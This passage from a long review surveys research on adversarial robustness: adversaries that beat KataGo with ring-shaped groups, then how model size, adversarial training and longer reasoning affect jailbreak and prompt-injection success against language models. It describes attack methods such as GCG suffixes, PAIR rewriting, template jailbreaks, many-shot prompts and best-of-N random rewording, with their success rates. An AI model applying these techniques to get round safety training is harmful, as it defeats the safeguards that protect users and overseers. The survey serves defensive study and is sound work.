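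A defender who can't wait for attackers to find adversaries must also spend compute searching for them. Finding the original adversary and the next eight took about 6,333 V100-days, which brings the defence's total compute to about 6,615 V100-days. The next successful attack took 1,005 V100-days, or 15% of the defence's total. By this count, the attacker again needs less compute than the defender, though the gap is smaller than the table's last column suggests.

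The transformer's adversary used 467% as much compute as its victim, but that percentage alone is a misleading measure of robustness. The transformer had trained for only 563 V100-days, while its adversary inherited 2,223 V100-days of training from work against KataGo and added 409 of new training. An attacker never needs more than 100% of the victim's compute to win half the games, because repeating the victim's own training produces an equal opponent.

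Each ratio is useful for a different decision. Someone deciding whether to patch a known attack should compare the effort of patching with the effort the attacker needs to succeed again, and by that measure the patch looks worthwhile. Someone who needs a program with no exploitable weakness has to find and fix every attack, because the attacker needs only one that still works.

### Why one ring teaches so little about another

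The victims had to learn to beat each version of the attack more or less separately, even though the attacks from the nine rounds are nearly the same to a person. The adversaries varied the size and position of the ring, the stones inside it and the order in which they built it. A person who knew how to beat one version could almost certainly beat the rest, usually by capturing the group inside the ring before the ring itself is captured.

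In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu attributes this to the enormous number of ways a fight between groups can turn out. The groups may have different numbers of liberties and may share some of them. Either may have a large eye, a small eye or none, and a third or fourth group may be involved. Each of these details can change who wins, and they can occur in almost any combination.

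Ordinary fights are just as varied, but self-play produces them constantly. For rings, the network relies on rules it learned from groups without loops. For example, players often judge whether an eye is real by counting how many of its four diagonal points the opponent controls. That works for most groups, but two eyes that look false by this test can keep a ring alive. People make the same mistake at first and usually correct it after a few examples. Wu says the network needs examples across many of the combinations.

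On this account, adding positions by hand should fix most of the cases that resemble them and leave scattered failures elsewhere. According to Wu, KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, but some combination of details will still defeat it. An adversary needs only one such combination and has no incentive to find others once it starts winning, so chance partly determines which ring it uses.

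The victims did generalise to some extent. Over the first four rounds they became steadily better at resisting the narrow-ring adversary, which they had never played, but then the improvement stopped. That adversary won only 5% of games against the final victim, whereas the ninth adversary, which was trained against the final victim, won 36% against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Training against a variety of adversaries may have covered more of the possible attacks than KataGo's hand-made positions had by December 2023.

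Tseng and colleagues conclude that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust. Nine rounds covered a small sample of the combinations Wu describes, and most of the compute went into finding the attacks, so finding them faster would help more than training the victim longer.

### A hybrid network and a much easier test

Results for another network seem to show that architecture can solve much of the problem. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes ResTNet, which alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. The paper reports that this design reduced the probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. (This Wu isn't KataGo's developer.)

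The researchers took 24 recorded games between the cyclic adversary and KataGo and started play from positions in which a ring was already on the board. ResTNet and an ordinary convolutional network each played the adversary 30 times from every position. The two percentages are the average shares of these games in which the attack succeeded, so they don't measure how often the adversary could create a ring from an empty board.

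ResTNet did better than the other network from all 24 positions on this test, and attacks against it succeeded between zero and 50% of the time. It also predicted more accurately which player would own each point at the end of the game. Both networks had ten blocks and had learned from the same million human games, so the architecture is a plausible reason for the difference.

However, the test used the original adversary without training it further against ResTNet. KataGo's hand-made positions had already reduced that adversary's win rate to zero in full games, yet new adversaries still beat KataGo. Ju and colleagues also tested a fairly small network. It won 60.9% of games against four early KataGo networks, which is little evidence of whether the design would protect a superhuman program.

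Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a shared cause of the weakness, since a program that only plays against copies of itself may never explore certain positions. But the convolutional network learned only from human games and still lost from most of the ring positions, so self-play can't be the only cause. A shortage of rings in the training data would explain the weakness in both kinds of program.

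### KataGo's own transformers

KataGo has since changed architecture. On 29 July 2026, its developers released the first official version that supports transformers, which they describe as stronger and more efficient than all earlier networks. The first transformers joined the main training run on 25 August, and self-play was to switch to them soon after. According to KataGo's training log, training was fast and healthy by 15 September, and fixing some problems could make the new networks stronger still.

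No one has published tests of these networks on cyclic positions or against newly trained adversaries. Their strength against other versions of KataGo doesn't show whether the weakness is fixed, because the earlier networks were also very strong by that measure. Tseng and colleagues' transformer is a reason not to assume that the change fixed it, but that network was trained for a small fraction of the time and without Wu's hand-made positions. Tseng and colleagues also didn't test the larger convolutional networks that KataGo introduced in May 2024, because attacking them would have required changes to the software.

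Several other defences remain possible. Tseng and colleagues suggest training a population of players with different strategies, so that each new player faces more than copies of itself. Another method, DeepNash, changes the learning process to bring the program closer to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. It has worked for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and a game tree $10^{175}$ times larger than Go's. A defender could also find attacks with less computation by disturbing the signals inside the network directly, instead of training an adversary to produce each disturbance through legal moves.

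Tseng and colleagues tried none of these. They also propose changing the threat model by updating the victim while the attacker is still learning. Every adversary in their experiments trained against fixed networks, often for hundreds of V100-days. A program that kept learning from its losses would take away that advantage, but its owner would have to keep paying for training as long as the program was in use.

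## Whether larger language models are harder to attack

Developers often release a language model in several sizes with the same basic design, so researchers can test fairly directly whether size alone makes a model more robust. Howe and colleagues ran the first large public study of this kind. Most of their models were classifiers that choose between two answers, not chatbots.

### Why they tested classifiers

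Failures are easier to count in a spam filter, whose answers are either right or wrong, than in a chatbot. People can disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, and researchers usually have to use another language model to grade the replies.

Classification also allows a comparison with very small models. A model with 7.6 million parameters can identify spam with 98% accuracy, but only models with at least 3 billion parameters refused more than 90% of harmful requests before any attack. The largest classifier was about 1,500 times the size of the smallest, whereas competent chatbots would have covered less than a fivefold range.

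Howe and colleagues made the classifiers from pretrained language models. They replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that picks a label, then trained each model on 20,000 examples. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They were all pretrained on the same text, about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so they differ mainly in size. The Qwen2.5 models, which are newer and much more capable, ranged from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

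The models performed six classification tasks. In four, they decided whether an email was spam (Spam), whether a film review was positive (IMDB), and which of two conversations showed a more helpful assistant (Helpful) or a more harmless one (Harmless). The other two were simple comparisons of whether two passwords matched (PasswordMatch) and which of two words was longer (WordLength). In a seventh task, GPT-4o judged whether the chat versions of Qwen2.5 refused harmful requests.

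All three attacks add a short string to the end of the text. RandomToken keeps trying random strings. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses the model's gradient to improve the string one token at a time. BEAST needs no gradient and builds the string token by token, keeping the most damaging candidates. The additions are mostly gibberish and shouldn't change the correct answer. The researchers checked a sample by hand for the tasks whose design did not guarantee this.

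### Mixed results without safety training

On IMDB, the GCG attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on Spam, it fooled a model with 6.7 billion parameters more often than one with 123.7 million. On WordLength, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam, and there was no clear trend on Helpful.

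The success rates cannot be compared between tasks, because GCG ran for ten steps on IMDB, Spam and PasswordMatch but two on the others. Howe and colleagues chose these numbers to keep the rates away from 0% and 100%. Within each task, they used the same number of steps for every model size.

Chance also had a large effect on robustness. For *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), an account of their early results, Howe, Zając and colleagues took copies of the same model from the last 3% of its pretraining, turned each into a classifier and attacked it. The copies differed widely in robustness. Using a different copy or random seed could matter more than doubling the model's size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase. The researchers suggest that training can end in many solutions that are about equally accurate on ordinary inputs but not equally robust, and that size has little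 influence on which one it reaches.

Each Pythia size had only one pretraining run, so the reversal on Spam could be an accident of a particular run. The fall on IMDB is too large to dismiss as chance, but it did not occur on other tasks.

### Why larger models refused more reliably

On the refusal task, robustness rose steadily with size, even though Howe and colleagues counted only requests that a model had refused before the attack. They attribute this to safety training, which the chat models had received but the classifiers had not. In separate experiments with adversarial training, larger models needed fewer attacked examples to become robust. Size may therefore help a model learn from safety training without giving much protection by itself.

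The refusal task can't isolate the effect of size. A model without safety training would rarely refuse a harmful request, leaving an attacker almost nothing to overcome. Qwen2.5's training is also less transparent than Pythia's, and its models may differ in more than size.

### Harder to fool, or only more expensive to run

Larger models in both the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families always took more total computation to attack. Larger Pythia models also took more attack steps, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed about the same number. The extra computation for Qwen2.5 therefore mostly reflects the computation needed to run a larger model.

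Howe and colleagues also measured how much an attacker gains from extra compute. They fitted

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}=a\,\log_{10}\kappa+b$$

where $\rho$ is the attack success rate and $\kappa$ is attack compute as a share of the model's pretraining compute. While success is rare, ten times the compute multiplies the success rate by about $10^a$. Larger models usually had a smaller $a$, so extra compute helped the attacker less. There were exceptions, including BEAST on Spam, where $a$ grew with the size of the Pythia model.

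In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for jailbreaks. They attacked the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 200 harmful requests and up to ten steps per request. Besides GCG, they used PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, and JailBroken, which puts the request into one of eight ready-made templates. They recorded how often each attack succeeded within ten steps and how much compute it took to succeed on half the requests. The table gives compute in teraFLOPs (trillions of operations).

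| Attack | Measure | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Compute to reach 50% success | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 |
| GCG | Success within ten steps | 99% | 81% | 73% |
| PAIR | Compute to reach 50% success | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| PAIR | Success within ten steps | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| JailBroken | Compute to reach 50% success | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 |
| JailBroken | Success within ten steps | 99% | 98% | 94% |

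GCG needed 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest. Most of that increase comes from the largest model being about 15 times as large, since GCG runs the model on 128 candidate strings at every step. The fall in the attack's success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence of resistance, because it doesn't depend on how much compute each step takes.

The templates still worked on 94% of requests to the largest model. The attack's compute rose 2.8 times, but most of the compute Ehghaghi and colleagues count is used by an 8-billion-parameter judge that checks each reply. An attacker who reads the replies doesn't need the judge. Attackers can choose their method, so greater resistance to GCG protects a model very little if templates work almost every time.

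Training made much more difference than size. The same study tested attacks on Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, after successive stages of training that left its size unchanged. JailBroken succeeded on 50% of requests after training on example answers, 67% after training on preferences between answers, and 90% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

An attacker can also avoid much of the computation needed to run a large model by developing the attack on a small one. Strings that Ehghaghi and colleagues developed on the smallest Qwen2.5 model worked on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B, a newer model with 8 billion parameters. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested prompt injections developed on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. When tailored to a single task, they succeeded 61.3% of the time on that model, 24.7% on one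 with 32 billion parameters and 24.4% on one with 235 billion. The paper suggests that size adds modest robustness, but the attacks were fixed, so the lower rates may only mean that the larger models differ from the one used to develop the attacks.

### An earlier test with human attackers

In 2022, Anthropic made a similar comparison with people as the attackers (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). It paid 324 crowdworkers to talk with models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters and try to make them say something harmful. The workers made 38,961 attempts and, unlike a fixed list of prompts, could change tactics in the middle of a conversation.

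At each size there were four kinds of model: a plain model, one prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, and two that used a separate model to score answers for harmlessness. One of these last two generated 16 answers and showed the worker the two with the best scores. The other was trained to produce high-scoring answers through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Only the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew. The models that selected from 16 answers were the hardest to attack overall, but they tended to avoid harm by giving evasive answers.

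The improvement in the RLHF models appeared in the harmlessness score, which they had been trained to raise. The workers' ratings of their own attacks showed no clear trend with size. Those ratings are also a rough measure, because reviewers of the same conversations often disagreed about whether an attack had worked. With only three sizes and two conflicting measures, the study is weak evidence that larger models are harder to attack, though it fits the later finding that size helps mainly in combination with safety training.

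### Attacks that exploit what larger models do well

Some attacks work better on larger models. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) wrote long prompts in which an invented assistant answers one harmful question after another, followed by the attacker's real request. Five of these exchanges had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently across several kinds of harmful behaviour.

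The attack appears to use ordinary in-context learning. With $n$ examples in the prompt, the average negative log-probability of a harmful answer follows

$$C\,n^{-\alpha}+K$$

A lower value means the harmful answer is more likely. $C$ sets the starting level, $K$ is the level the curve approaches with very many examples, and $\alpha$ determines how quickly it falls. If $K$ is zero, halving the value takes 16 times as many examples when $\alpha$ is 0.25, but only four times as many when $\alpha$ is 0.5. Anil and colleagues tested models from the Claude 2.0 family, all of which had been through reinforcement learning, and found that $\alpha$ tended to be larger in larger models, so the attacker needed fewer examples. Ordinary safety training raised $C$ but did not reduce $\alpha$, so a long enough prompt could still work.

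The link between size and $\alpha$ doesn't hold for everything a model learns from examples. In an older family of models, Anil and colleagues could fit results on general-knowledge questions and school mathematics with the same $\alpha$ at every size. Larger models did better on these tasks because they started from a better level.

Howe and colleagues asked whether many-shot attacks work because of the harmful examples or because the prompt is long. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested this on open Llama and Qwen2.5 models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Length mattered more than the number of examples. Harmless examples worked about as well as harmful ones or better, and meaningless Latin-like filler could make Llama models answer harmful requests. The paper also reports that larger models were more vulnerable to the filler. However,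 these prompts opened with an instruction designed to make the model misbehave, and the models mostly resisted when the instruction was safe. The study shows that long prompts can weaken refusals without harmful examples, but it doesn't rule out the learning that Anil and colleagues describe.

Larger models have also done worse on other tasks where the attacker's text is something the model can understand and act on. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested models that rank documents by relevance, hiding instructions in a document to change the ranking. In the Gemma-3 family, vulnerability rose fairly steadily with size. Larger Qwen3 models also tended to be more vulnerable, but the trend was less regular. One attack worked 99.9% of the time on the smallest Qwen3 model, more often than on any larger one.

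*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) tested models by inserting a harmful question and a short jailbreak into their reasoning, and the smallest model in each family resisted best. This is plausibly because larger models are better at following text in their context, including text from an attacker, but that wouldn't explain every result. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested reward models, which score answers and help train other models, at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Inserted sentences fooled the larger models more often, but across all the attacks the 3-billion-parameter size was generally the most robust.

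### What newer comparisons add

Results from 2026 on prompt injection are also mixed. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, found lower attack success for the larger model within both the Llama and Gemma families, but no consistent link between size and robustness overall. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found that instructions hidden in web pages worked 4.2% of the time on small models, 0.6% on medium-sized ones and 1.2% on large ones.

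Low rates like these don't always mean that a model resisted, because in many cases it failed before producing any usable output. Counting only the cases a model handled correctly before the attack removes failures at the user's task, but the model may still be too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions. So a more capable model could have a higher attack success rate even if it were no easier to divert from the user's task.

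The success rate of attacks can vary more between model families than between sizes within a family. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) tested five Qwen2.5 models and one Llama model. Among the Qwen2.5 models with at least 90% clean accuracy, injections succeeded 47.0% of the time at 7 billion parameters and 42.5% at 14 billion, though the researchers had compressed the larger model to fit on their hardware. Injections succeeded 27.1% of the time against the Llama model, which had 8 billion parameters and similar clean accuracy.

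Jailbreak success also varies widely between models of similar size. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports a success rate of 62.0% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 18.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Larger models tended to be more robust across the seven it tested, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success. However, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 12% of the time. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which describes a public prompt-injection competition, similarly found that a model's family and training mattered more than its general capability.

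## When attacker and defender both spend more compute

Larger chat models resisted attacks better mainly when they had also had safety training. To study the combination of size and safety training, Howe and colleagues adversarially trained their classifiers at each size. They also measured how much more compute an attacker needs to keep succeeding when the defender trains for longer.

### Training in rounds

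The classifiers had already learned their tasks but had never seen an attack. Each round of adversarial training had four steps:

1. Run the GCG attack on 200 training examples, against the model in its current state.
2. Add the results to a pool of attacked examples, which grows from round to round.
3. Draw 1,000 examples from this pool and from 20,000 clean examples, and train the model on them.
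4. Save a copy of the model for testing.

The first training round mixes 200 attacked examples with 800 clean ones. From the fourth round on, the mix is 800 attacked and 200 clean, and attacked examples that are recent or cause a high loss are more likely to be sampled. The attack also increases from 8 steps per example at the start to 64 at the end, because a weak attack soon stops finding failures to train on. In the main tests, GCG runs for 128 steps.

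On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or rose, whereas adversarial training lowers image classifiers' clean accuracy by several points. One plausible reason is that gibberish at the end of an email provides no information about whether the email is spam, so a model loses nothing useful by learning to ignore it.

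After adversarial training, the models' failure rate started much lower, but it still rose smoothly as the attacker used more compute, as it had before the training.

### Fewer examples, more compute

Larger models needed fewer rounds to become robust but more compute in total. Training a model on one token takes about six operations per parameter, and finding an attack requires running the model many times. Each example therefore takes about ten times as much compute for a model ten times as large. To use the same total compute as the smaller model, the larger one would have to become robust from a tenth as many examples, but it needed more.

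Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, estimated both trends from Howe's public data, after registering the method and the decision rule in advance. The main analysis covers eight Pythia models with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, trained on the Spam task. Canale measured how much adversarial training each needed before a 128-step GCG attack succeeded at most 10% of the time. For a model with $N$ parameters,

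$$\text{examples}\propto N^{-0.42}\qquad\qquad\text{defence compute}\propto N^{0.60}$$

In adversarial training, a model ten times as large needed about 38% as many examples and four times as much compute. Pretraining compute rises tenfold for the same increase in size, so adversarial training compute fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. On three other tasks, the exponent for compute was between 0.35 and 0.49.

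These exponents may overstate the advantage of larger models. To use similar amounts of compute at every size, Howe and colleagues trained the smallest models for 60 rounds and the largest for five. The small models therefore faced attacks that strengthened more slowly, which probably made them seem to need more compute to defend than they do. Canale repeated the fit on the four smallest sizes, which all had the same number of rounds, and got an exponent of 0.25, but the 95% interval of −0.37 to 0.87 is too wide to be conclusive.

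Larger models may also need fewer examples partly because they start closer to the target robustness. Howe and colleagues found that models that were more robust before adversarial training kept their lead but did not extend it.

### The slope for a single model

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues plotted attack compute against defence compute. Defence compute, $D$, is the running total for adversarial training, and attack compute, $A$, is what GCG needs per input to succeed 2% of the time. Both axes are logarithmic, and for a given model the results roughly follow a straight line:

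$$A = k\,D^{\,b}$$

The slope of the line is $b$, and $k$ sets its height. If $b$ were 1, an attacker would have to double the attack compute to keep the same success rate when the defence compute doubled. Every measured slope was below 1, so the attacker needed a smaller proportional increase than the defender.

An illustrative value of $b=0.5$ shows how much this can matter. If the defender uses 100 times as much compute, the attacker needs only

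$$100^{0.5}=10$$

times as much. With $b=0.9$, the attacker would need 63 times as much, so it makes a large difference how far the slope is below 1.

A slope below 1 means that adversarial training has diminishing returns. It doesn't mean that attacks are cheap, because that also depends on $k$.

### How larger models could favour the defender

Each line describes a model of one size, but a defender can also switch to a larger model. The lines for larger models were higher, so a larger model took more compute to attack than a smaller one with the same defence compute. The table again uses invented numbers. The larger model has 30 times the $k$ of the smaller one, and both have $b=0.5$.

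| | Attack compute needed at $D=1$ | Attack compute needed at $D=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, $k=1$ | 1 | 10 |
| Larger model, $k=30$ | 30 | 300 |

Raising $D$ from 1 to 100 on the smaller model makes the attacker use 10 times as much compute, and also switching to the larger model increases this to 300 times. The most compute a defender can force the attacker to use can therefore grow faster than defence compute, even though each model's line has a slope below 1.

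Canale's exponent allows a rough check with real data. A model ten times as large requires four times as much adversarial training to keep GCG's success rate at 10%. The attacker still runs 128 steps, but each step takes ten times as much compute. Across model sizes, the slope is therefore about $1/0.60\approx1.7$, which favours the defender.

That calculation leaves out the compute needed to pretrain the larger model, which also rises tenfold and is roughly 300 to 3,000 times as large as the compute for adversarial training. If the defender's total includes pretraining, the slope falls to about 1. As with the compute ratios in Go, the right total depends on the decision. A developer who wants the larger model anyway, for its abilities, gets the extra robustness for little additional compute, but one who builds it only to resist attacks has to count the pretraining compute too.

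Howe and colleagues conclude that, if the trend continues, sufficiently large models could take more compute to attack than to defend. This is an extrapolation, because the attacker had the advantage at every size they tested, and even the largest model was small by 2026 standards. The largest models also trained for only five rounds, so the line for each one depends on only a few checkpoints. Both sides used GCG, so the defender knew which attack to expect.

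### Attacks that were not in the training

Howe and colleagues also tested the trained models on attacks they had not seen. Training on GCG protected models of all sizes well against the weaker BEAST attack. Training on the much weaker RandomToken attack gave less protection against GCG, whose success rate fell from above 95% to below 75% on small models and fell less on large ones. Canale found that no model trained this way reached the 10% target, at any size or amount of training. The lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%.

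The researchers then moved the attack string from the end of the text to 90% of the way through. Large Pythia models kept most of their robustness on the Spam task, while smaller ones improved more slowly with training or stopped improving. When the researchers placed the string at the beginning, no size of model was reliably robust. They ran that test only once per model because it took much more compute.

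A larger model therefore seems to generalize somewhat more broadly from the same attacks, though still narrowly. To a person, gibberish is equally irrelevant at the start or end of an email. KataGo had similar difficulty with new versions of the cyclic attack. The slopes were also worse for the defender when the test attack differed from the training attack.

Safety training against one type of attack can make a model more vulnerable to another. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B, a chat model with 4 billion parameters, with a version that had extra safety training through reinforcement learning. The extra training reduced the success rate of PAIR, which rewrites requests in ordinary language, from 98% to 75%. The success rate of ready-made templates fell only from 86% to 83%, while GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the attacks used in training,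 which were in natural language and looked nothing like GCG's strings.

A defender could try to cover more attacks by training an attacking model alongside the defended one, so that each adapts to the other. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) does this and reports that the defended models are competitive in both safety and usefulness. But the attacking model tends to settle on a few kinds of attack, which may leave the defended model open to others. Methods for keeping its wording varied did not solve this, because it can word the same strategy in many ways.

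### Success after many attempts

An attacker who lacks the access to a model's internals that GCG requires can still send many versions of a request. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested this on leading models of the time with 159 harmful requests. They made small random changes to the spelling and capitalization of each request and sent up to 10,000 versions, stopping when one worked. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when asked once without changes, 41% within 100 attempts, and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o answered 89% within 10,000.

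Success followed a regular curve. If $R$ is the share of requests that succeed within $n$ attempts, then approximately

$$-\ln R = a\,n^{-c}$$

where $a$ and $c$ depend on the model. The two figures for Claude give $c\approx0.28$ and $a\approx3.2$, so each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves $-\ln R$. The curve through those two points predicts 75% success at 6,000 attempts, and Hughes and colleagues report 74%. If it continued, a million attempts would succeed on about 93% of requests. From the first 1,000 attempts, they could predict success at 10,000 to within 4.4 percentage points on average. Their predictions were usually too low for the models that proved most vulnerable.

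This power law is surprising because the chance that every attempt at a single request fails should fall exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that all $n$ attempts fail is $0.99^n$, which is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that individual requests follow this exponential. The power law appears only in the average, because some requests are far harder than others. If a request has a 0.01% chance of success per attempt, there is still a 90% chance that 1,000 attempts all fail. As attackers succeed on the easy requests, the average depends more and more on the hard ones, and progress slows.

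This also explains why a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was an exception. Success against it rose faster than any power law because it had no group of very hard requests, and every request succeeded within the budget.

If the spread of difficulty determines the curve, a tester can estimate that spread from a small number of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that an attack's success on the first attempt can be misleading. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text initially did worse than a more sophisticated attack but had overtaken it by the 15th attempt.

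Two other papers dispute the shape of the curve. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that success normally grows slowly with the number of attempts, as a power law would predict, but grows exponentially when the attacker also injects adversarial text into the prompt. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that there is no fixed power law. In tests on small open models, the exponent for the share of requests still unbroken rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 within a thousand. Biroli attributes the exponential stretch to short lists of test requests, because once only the hardest request is left, the average follows that request's own exponential. This explains Biroli's data, but those tests used random changes rather than injected text, so injection may still have its own effect.

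Biroli's absolute success rates are unreliable, because when people checked the answers from one model that the main automatic judge had flagged as harmful, they agreed on only 14%. But the exponent also rose under a stricter judge. If Biroli is right, a power law fitted to the first hundred attempts will underestimate how often a persistent attacker succeeds.

Repeated attempts also make a defence's effect easier to see. When each attempt has a small chance of success, a defence that makes that chance ten times smaller means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues spent $9 attacking GPT-4o with up to 100 attempts per request, and half of the requests succeeded. A defence that made each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, on every request, would have raised the cost of the same result to about $90.

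### What the comparison leaves out

The slope compares proportional increases in compute, but it doesn't show that the defender does adversarial training once to protect every input, while the attack compute in Howe's plot is the amount needed for a single input. On Spam, an attack using a millionth of a model's pretraining compute succeeded half the time before adversarial training. Adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, as much as ten of these attacks, reduced the success rate to under 10%.

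Spending more compute on defence works well against someone who wants to send thousands of spam emails, each with its own attack string, because the attacker's total compute soon exceeds the defender's. It is much less effective against someone with one valuable target, who can spend many times the usual compute on a single success.

The attacker also needs less compute per target if one attack can be reused. Howe and colleagues ran GCG separately on each input, so their figures assume no reuse. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time, but five attempts per success is often far fewer than the first success took. Reuse on a different model has limits. The strings that Ehghaghi and colleagues developed on a small model soon stopped improving against a larger one, no matter how much more compute they spent on them.

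Attackers can also choose a more efficient method than GCG. In *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran compared four types of jailbreak by the compute each used. Attacks that reworded the prompt were more efficient than those that, like GCG, optimised a string. For each type, success rose quickly with compute and then levelled off. So $k$ and $b$ describe only one attack against one defence.

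The defender may also be able to find a more efficient method, such as latent adversarial training, which disturbs the signals inside the model instead of searching for strings of tokens. Howe and colleagues suggest that this could change the slopes in the defender's favour. Latent adversarial training is also an option for Go programs.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the compute for latent adversarial training by a further 29.6% on average, partly by updating far fewer of the model's parameters. If robustness stays the same, this reduction raises $k$ but leaves $b$ unchanged. With the illustrative slope of 0.5, a defender who used the freed compute for more training would force the attacker to use only about 19% more compute. Raising the slope would require each further round of training to add more robustness than it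 does now, for example by protecting the model against attacks it has not yet seen.

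## Whether longer reasoning makes a model robust

Adversarial training protects a language model mainly against attacks like the ones it trained on. Longer reasoning might also protect it against attacks that nobody predicted. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. If an email contains an instruction to forward the user's files, the model can use those steps to work out who wrote the instruction, compare it with what the user asked for, and disregard it. This check doesn't depend on the attacker's exact wording. Longer reasoning requires more inference compute on every query, just as more search in KataGo requires more compute on every move.

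Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this idea on OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. They only had the models reason for longer, with no adversarial training for the tasks and no information about the attacks.

### Text that the model has orders to ignore

The simplest tasks were addition, multiplication and competition mathematics. Each prompt instructed the model to ignore everything between two markers, and the attacker could write almost anything there. The attacker won if the model answered 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. These tasks are artificial, but they make it clear whether an attack has worked.

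Zaremba and colleagues varied the attacker's effort separately from the length of the model's reasoning. In one attack, effort meant the length of a many-shot prompt. In another, it meant the number of attempts, up to 25, by an attacking language model that was given feedback on its earlier failures. More effort raised the attack success rate, but for any fixed effort, the rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

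In one transcript that shows the check, the attacker supplied 22 example multiplication problems, all with the answer 42. The model's reasoning included the option of following the pattern, then identified that the examples were all between the markers. The model calculated 66 × 53 correctly.

A little more reasoning sometimes helped the attacker. When the attacker's goal was to make the model give seven times the correct answer, the success rate rose at first and fell only with longer reasoning. The model had to solve the problem and then multiply the result, which it couldn't do if it barely reasoned.

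The results were similar on a more realistic task, answering a question from a web page where the attacker had planted instructions. Longer reasoning reduced the attacker's success rate to zero in most settings. It also made the models safer against a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks, judged by the worst tenth of their replies to each harmful request.

A measured rate of zero can still hide rare successes, which would be enough for an attacker who can make thousands of attempts.

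### Rules that leave room for argument

Longer reasoning did little to stop attacks when it was unclear what the rule prohibited. Zaremba and colleagues gave their attacking model a list of harmful requests and let it look for any wording that produced relevant information. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target model reasoned.

The attacking model often removed the signs of bad intent, turning a request for help with something harmful into a general question about the same subject, which OpenAI's policy might allow the target model to answer. The automatic grader then compared the reply with the original request and counted the attack as a success. Zaremba and colleagues attribute these successes to the mismatch between the grader and the policy rather than to a lack of robustness. That is a reasonable explanation of the model's behaviour, but the defender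 still has a problem if the reply contains what the attacker wanted.

They compare the model to a judge. More time helps a judge apply a clear law to an unusual case, but it doesn't close a loophole in the law.

Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They searched until they had 20 successful prompts at each level, then tried each prompt at the other four.

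| | Level 1 (shortest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (longest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Twenty successes per level are too few to tell the middle three levels apart, but the longest reasoning clearly did better than the shortest, roughly doubling the attackers' work. The benefit was much smaller than on the arithmetic tasks, and people still broke the model at every level.

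### Attacks on the amount of reasoning

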